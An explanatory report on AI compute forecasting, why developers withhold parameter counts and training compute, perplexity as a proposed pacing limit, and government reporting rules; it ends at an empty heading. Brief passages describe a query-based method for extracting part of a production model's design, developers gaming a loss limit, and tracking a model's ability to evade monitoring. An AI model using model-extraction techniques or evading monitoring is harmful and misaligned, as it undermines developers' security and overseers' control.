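Cotra had expected a shortfall of this kind, which is why she multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 and still gave it only 5% weight. No known training run has reached her adjusted 10²⁸ FLOP in physical compute. But she stated that figure in terms of 2020 methods, and algorithms have improved since. If they really became three times as efficient each year, Astra's effective compute is:

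9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP

By this measure, developers passed the lifetime anchor in early 2025, with Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. Astra's effective compute is about 70 times the lifetime anchor, and the short-horizon anchor is about 150 times higher still. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in about two years. The calculation is rough, because a threefold gain on today's tests may not be a threefold gain towards a transformative model.

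### What forecasters use now

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project kept Cotra's idea of effective compute but based their forecasts on measurements of AI instead of the brain. Their model originally used METR's task lengths to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would require, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028.

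This method has its own version of the horizon problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up their engineers.

Their November update drew mainly on a METR investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence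 for this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In other words, AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given this a chance of under 4% of happening so soon, according to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By "superhuman" they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

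They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained with each point on a combined benchmark | July or December 2027 |
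| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

These methods start from how much work AI does now, which is closer to what the forecasters want to predict, and none needs an estimate of the brain's computation. But they aren't independent, because several use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate for Anthropic. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them, and an error in that evidence could shift several of the dates together, much as the single study of image classifiers that Cotra relied on shifted hers.

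Assessments of the same group's recent predictions changed within months. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in a scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped write the year before. By July they had raised this to about 75%. In November, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to research was running five months ahead of the scenario.

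## Why do AI developers withhold parameter counts and training compute?

AI developers withhold these figures mainly because competitors could use them. This is the reason they state most clearly, and it is also the most plausible. OpenAI has also cited safety, but a parameter count or a FLOP total would do little to help a thief or an attacker. Observers suspect other motives, such as avoiding regulation, but have little evidence for them.

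### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave its 175 billion parameters, its 96 layers and the 300 billion tokens it trained on. An appendix lists its training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which anyone can check with the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Three years later, OpenAI published nearly 100 pages about GPT-4 but declined to give details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It included a chart to show that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but the chart gives training compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Readers can see that a test model took a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much compute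 either model took.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to matter more in time. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

Google changed its practice in the same year. It had published the size of PaLM, 540 billion parameters, in 2022, but when it announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it said only that the new model was smaller and had taken more compute to train. Within a week, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which together imply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

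Developers now withhold more than parameter counts. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as without any training code. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and four came with open-source training code.

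### Scoring the companies

The most detailed measurement of this secrecy is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes about its main model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern how people use it.

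Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Nine of the 100 items concern compute: the total for the final training run, the total including experiments, how long training took, the hardware, who provided it, the energy used, the carbon emitted, the water used, and how the company divides its computing among teams.

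| Company | Model | Compute items disclosed (of 9) | What they were | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 | All | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 | All | 72 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Duration, hardware, provider, division among teams | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 | Provider and one other | 66 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | Provider, carbon | 31 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | Provider | 41 |
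| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 | Provider | 39 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 | Provider | 26 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | Provider | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | None | 46 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | None | 35 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | None | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | None | 14 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. The compute provider is the easiest item to disclose, especially for companies like Google that use their own machines. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute were also the most secretive about it.

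A company that rents its computers can earn a point without publishing a number, by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. A figure can also sometimes be estimated when a company got no point for it. Alibaba got no point for training compute, but it had published that the largest Qwen 3 model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

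#### Did transparency really fall?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Most of the drop comes from changes to the index.

The 2025 index included four new companies, whose scores average 21.5, and several companies from 2024 were no longer in it. For the nine companies scored in both years, the fall is much smaller:

all companies scored: 58 → 41, a fall of 17 points

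the same nine companies: 55 → 49, a fall of 6 points

About two-thirds of the drop is therefore due to scoring different companies. The remaining six points are hard to interpret because the questions also changed. Fifty-five of the 100 were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the new criteria but still presents the fall as a decline in transparency.

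Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train and had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but it disclosed neither figure for its 2025 model. Meta described the training of Llama 3.1 in detail but published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. However, IBM and Writer raised their scores on the index considerably.

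### What a rival could learn

Competition is the motive companies admit to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing measurements of the company's models "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Companies have said little about how a rival would use a parameter count or a compute total, but it isn't hard to work out.

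The number of active parameters reveals roughly what a model costs to run. Take a model with 100 billion of them, which needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A million tokens then take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Chips are inefficient at generating text, so suppose that an H100 manages a tenth of its peak speed, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and costs $2 an hour:

2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 2,000 s, or about $1.10

If the developer charges $10 for those tokens, a competitor can see that it has plenty of room to undercut the price, and a large customer can ask for a discount. DeepSeek once published this kind of calculation about itself. In early 2025 it put the cost of serving its models for a day at about $87,000, and the theoretical revenue at full price at about $562,000. (Its real revenue was much lower, because it offered discounts and a free app.)

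Figures for size and data can also reveal a better method. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that this was a poor use of compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but trained on over four times as much text and performed better. They published the numbers, and other developers soon adopted the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A company that made a similar discovery today would have good reason to keep its parameter and token counts secret.

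The published size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, also gave imitators a target. Within about two years, AI21 Labs had built a model with 178 billion parameters, Meta one with 175 billion, and BigScience, an international group of researchers, one with 176 billion.

A developer gives up some commercial advantage by publishing these figures, even if well-funded rivals can often find them out anyway. A rival's estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is much less useful for setting prices than the true figure. Still, rivals hire one another's staff, read the same leaks, and can make better estimates than outsiders because they know what their own models cost, so secrecy may mostly affect the public, academics and smaller companies.

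Wan and colleagues also infer a competitive motive, since companies may see their huge investments in computing as what sets them apart. However, they conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is mostly each company's choice. That conclusion fits the overall scores better than the scores on the nine compute items. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, which trained most of the largest known models, disclosed at most two of those items. IBM and Writer disclosed all nine, but they put the cost of building their models at about $10 million and $7–8 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs. Both sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Their openness shows that a company can publish these figures and stay in business, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so.

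### Size as a sales figure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that parameter counts distract people. At an event in April 2023 he compared the pursuit of higher counts to chip makers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s, when companies competed over a number that buyers didn't need. He said the important thing was what a model could do, and that OpenAI would happily make models smaller if that worked better.

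In 2021 the head of the chip company Cerebras told Wired, based on conversations with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. That figure is also the low estimate for the number of synapses in a human brain. By early 2023 a chart of the rumour, showing GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4, had spread widely online. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the chart in an interview and said that people were setting themselves up for disappointment.

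A model's size is a poor guide to its quality. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. That ratio implies that Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, the number Elon Musk gave at an investor conference in November 2025.

But withholding parameter counts doesn't stop misleading numbers from spreading. The 100-trillion rumour spread because there was no official figure to contradict it, and the rumour of 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra circulates for the same reason. Companies also advertise benchmark scores and chip counts, which can also mislead. Another possible motive is that buyers might expect a lower price if they learned that a new model was smaller than the previous one, even if it was better. This is only a guess, and no company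 is known to have said it.

### Theft and copying

In 2023, OpenAI cited safety as a reason for withholding parameter counts and training compute, but didn't explain what harm the figures could do. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have also cited security as a reason for keeping other information private. The figures could plausibly help someone steal a model or build a similar one.

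A thief would need to copy a model's parameters, so larger models take longer to steal. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 1.4 terabytes in its compact form, would take three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and nearly two weeks at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave its systems, because model files are so large. A thief with enough access to copy the file could also see its size, though knowing the size in advance might help with planning.

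*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that outsiders can sometimes work out part of a model's design by sending it queries. In its last step, a language model turns a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of about 100,000 possible tokens. Because all the scores come from that shorter list, they can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. The researchers found the list's length by sending a model thousands of queries and counting the independent ways in which its scores varied. The list had 1,024 numbers in one small OpenAI model and 2,048 in another. They also found the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, under an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the method harder to use. The companies clearly treat such details as sensitive, but their reaction doesn't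 show whether they were worried about attackers or competitors.

The safety argument, that disclosure could help others build a similar model, is reasonable for training methods, code, data and detailed designs, but weak for parameter counts and training compute. Someone who learned that Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would still need about 100,000 advanced chips and the knowledge to use them. A rounded total, such as "about 10²⁷", would reveal even less.

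Companies can also be more secretive about security than necessary. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this at the level of detail they ask for causes little or no loss of security.

### Avoiding regulation

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union. A company that publishes a figure above the threshold confirms that the law covers it. Observers therefore suspect that some companies withhold their figures to avoid confirming this, but no company is known to have given that reason.

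The timing counts against avoiding regulation as the original motive, since OpenAI stopped publishing these figures in March 2023, before either the United States or the European Union had adopted a compute threshold. Withholding a figure from the public also doesn't change a company's legal duties, which depend on the compute it actually used, and regulators can ask for the figure in private. But secrecy does make it harder for anyone else to notice if a company fails to comply.

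Legal risk is a more convincing explanation for secrecy about training data. Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. A company worried about its data may also withhold the number of training tokens, which outsiders need to calculate training compute.

### The case for publishing

Forecasters need compute figures to tell whether models are improving because developers use more chips or because they use chips better. Cotra's main error in 2020 was about how well developers use chips, and a similar error would be hard to spot today without reliable figures. Governments have the same difficulty when they try to compare countries. Stanford HAI finds that American models take more compute to train than Chinese ones, but warns that it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because American developers don't report their figures.

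The figures would also help outsiders check companies' claims about safety and energy. Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in building their models. Among the large American technology companies, Meta disclosed only its carbon emissions, which it calculated as 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4 based on the electricity grids it used. Stanford HAI estimates 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4, 36 times as much, but this estimate depends on outsiders' guesses about how long xAI's chips ran.

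Errors in such estimates are easy to miss when there is no official number to check them against. The full AI Index chapter states that a year of answers from GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people drink. Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives the figure as 1.2 million. The lower figure matches the one in a 2025 paper, *How Hungry is AI?*, so the higher one is probably a misprint.

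Developers have answered the criticism about energy with figures for single requests. Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, and two months later Google gave 0.24 for a typical text request to Gemini. Wan and colleagues object that these figures leave out training, and that most companies don't publish how many requests they handle. OpenAI did tell Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day:

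2.5 × 10⁹ × 0.34 Wh ≈ 850 MWh a day, or an average of 35 MW

That is less than 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI reported for the end of the year. Growth, research and spare capacity account for some of the gap, but the figure for an average query explains very little of the company's power use. Mistral went further in 2025 and published the emissions from training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months, about 20,400 tonnes. The index scored a different Mistral model, so the company got no credit for this disclosure.

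Companies that declined to take part in the index gave less substantial replies. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Developers can compromise by sharing the figures in confidence. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details of GPT-4 to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026 shows how this can work. METR could draw conclusions that outsiders without such access could not have reached, but the public has to take some of them on trust.

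### Choosing what to reveal

Companies publicise large numbers when it helps them. OpenAI told Axios and other news outlets about Astra's 100,000 GPUs, which showed investors, customers and potential recruits that it can build and run a cluster of that size. It didn't reveal how long the training run lasted or how efficiently the chips worked, so rivals can't calculate the cost.

Relative claims work in a similar way. Inflection compared its training compute with GPT-4's, and Google compared PaLM 2 with PaLM. Knowing that one model took more compute than another doesn't help measure either one without the other's total. Anthropic's upper limit for most of its frontier models is more useful because it ruled out some outside estimates.

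Listed companies must also tell investors how much they spend. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $91 billion. These figures are reliable because investors can sue over false ones. But they combine AI chips with buildings, networks and equipment for advertising or cloud customers, so a company can report them without revealing what any one model cost.

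Releasing a model's weights reveals its parameter count, but developers can still withhold training details, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. DeepSeek published the number of training tokens and chip-hours for V3, the model it built DeepSeek-R1 from. Open-weight developers scored higher in the index on average than closed ones, but Stanford HAI warns against assuming that a company that releases its weights will be open about anything else.

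### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that shows how well its models predict but not what went into them. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety limits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

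loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so these must be losses. If they are natural logarithms for each token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. A change this small can accompany a large gain in ability because most tokens are easy to guess, and knowledge and reasoning help with the rest.

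In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss figure for GPT-5.2 was about the same as for GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either. Loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. The losses are consistent with Epoch AI's argument that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but they can't confirm it because loss also depends on data and methods.

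Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to go beyond an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

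One argument for limiting loss instead of training compute is that loss also reflects better algorithms. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute could stay under a compute limit and keep improving, but a limit on loss would still stop it.

Pachocki himself listed four difficulties with a limit on perplexity: comparing different companies, linking a score to specific dangers, missing progress made after pre-training, and not knowing how low loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think a limit would be better than none.

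On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the loss curve of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) recounts, is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

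Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to AI's share of the work of building new models.

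Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ability rose over time at 52% (95% interval 35–75%) of the rate for the best open-weight models. If the same applied to closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

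The two companies' curves are comparable only in shape. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a lower number from one doesn't mean a better model. OpenAI's scores may not be fully comparable with each other either. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text each time. To compare Claude with GPT, the companies would have to test both on the same unseen text and measure loss per character instead of per token.

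## What must developers report to governments, and how much of it becomes public?

No law in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to publish a model's training compute or parameter count. The EU comes closest, because developers of the largest models must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, how much compute they used, but officials have to keep the figure confidential. California has special rules for models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but doesn't ask developers to report the figure. A US federal reporting rule lasted less than 15 months.

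| Law | Threshold | What developers report | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Training compute, parameters, energy, risks, incidents | The Commission's AI Office | A summary of the training content |
| US executive order (Oct 2023 to Jan 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Training activities, security, safety tests | Department of Commerce | Nothing |
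| California's SB 53 (since Jan 2026) | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Serious incidents, summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | A safety plan and a report on each model, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act (from Jan 2027) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Serious incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety plan, with redactions |
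| China's generative AI measures (since Aug 2023) | No compute threshold | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | The names of registered services |

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for developers. The lower level covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. This is a low bar. One of the Commission's own examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

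6 × 6 × 10⁸ parameters × 3.6 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The higher level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is legally presumed to belong to this level, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute.

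According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The second condition matters because a cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the probable speed of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, reaches that threshold in 28 hours. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run starts, since they have to arrange the chips in advance. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it.

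Developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office gets this documentation only on request. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the compute and time used for training, and the energy used. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter description that also covers architecture and parameters, but the developer can protect its trade secrets, so they may never see the exact number of parameters.

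Models with free, open-source licences are exempt from some of this paperwork unless they have systemic risk. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which rules apply. With 104 billion active parameters, it would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

Moonshot hasn't published its token count, so only Moonshot and any official it has told can know whether Kimi K3 crossed the line.

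### How the EU counts FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. Developers can use the same two methods as Epoch AI, based either on the hardware or on the number of operations. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

The reported figure must be accurate to within 30%. If OpenAI reported 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra, for example, the true amount should lie between 6.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷. That is more precise than Epoch AI's estimates, which can be off by a factor of three even at its best confidence grade. Still, a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, send no notification, and turn out to have used 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

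It is harder to decide what counts as training. As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) includes all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pre-training. So does the work of generating private synthetic data, including any that the developer throws away. In the Commission's example, a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten for training. If the same model then learns from them, and all the samples are equally long, the cost per parameter per token position is:

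writing 100 samples: 100 × 2 = 200 FLOP

learning from 10 samples: 10 × 6 = 60 FLOP

More than three-quarters of the compute goes into generating text, most of which the developer discards. An outsider who knew only the number of training tokens would miss this compute.

The total excludes compute used for failed experiments, safety testing and training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger model. If the synthetic data that earlier GPT models generated for Astra is private, the compute used to generate it counts towards Astra's total, but the compute used to train those models doesn't.

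The Commission also has to decide when a product is a new model. It treats all versions that one developer derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever their names. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 could still have months left if it came from the same run as one of those models. The Commission acknowledges that unpublished technical details may be needed to determine whether it did.

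### What the Commission keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so a journalist can't get Astra's parameter count just by asking the AI Office. The main document the public gets is the summary of training content, which covers the kinds and rough amounts of data used to train a model.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, again subject to trade secret protection. An entry would suggest that training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it took twice that or 100 times as much. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say even which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

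The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

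The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports. Those questions were about incidents and safety practices rather than model size.

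Nobody outside the companies routinely checks the compute figures. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. This would take technical staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For now, an employee might be the most likely person to expose a false figure, using the confidential whistleblower tool announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

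### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in tests where people tried to make it behave dangerously.

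Congress had passed no AI reporting law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the president to direct industry, and to collect information from it, for national defence. Under the act, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials cannot publish its information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and internal connections faster than a set threshold. About 100,000 H100 chips running at 16-bit precision would reach that computing speed.

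In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the first two models known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, came out the following month. xAI and OpenAI may well have reported them during training, but any reports would have been confidential.

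### California and New York

California's SB 53 is a less strict successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate the largest models. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

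When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a "transparency report". According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither list includes compute or parameters.

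Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that these reports are exempt from public records laws and the public will get an anonymised annual summary instead.

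The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. In the EU, the Commission expects developers of models with systemic risk to report such a theft even if no one is killed or injured.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction and keep the original, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. They don't need these exemptions to withhold their training compute, because the law doesn't require them to disclose it. The penalties are also small for such large companies. Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. By comparison, the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

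New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety plan, which they can redact, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require developers to publish any model's training compute either.

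Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None of them is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably check a compute figure themselves.

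### China's register

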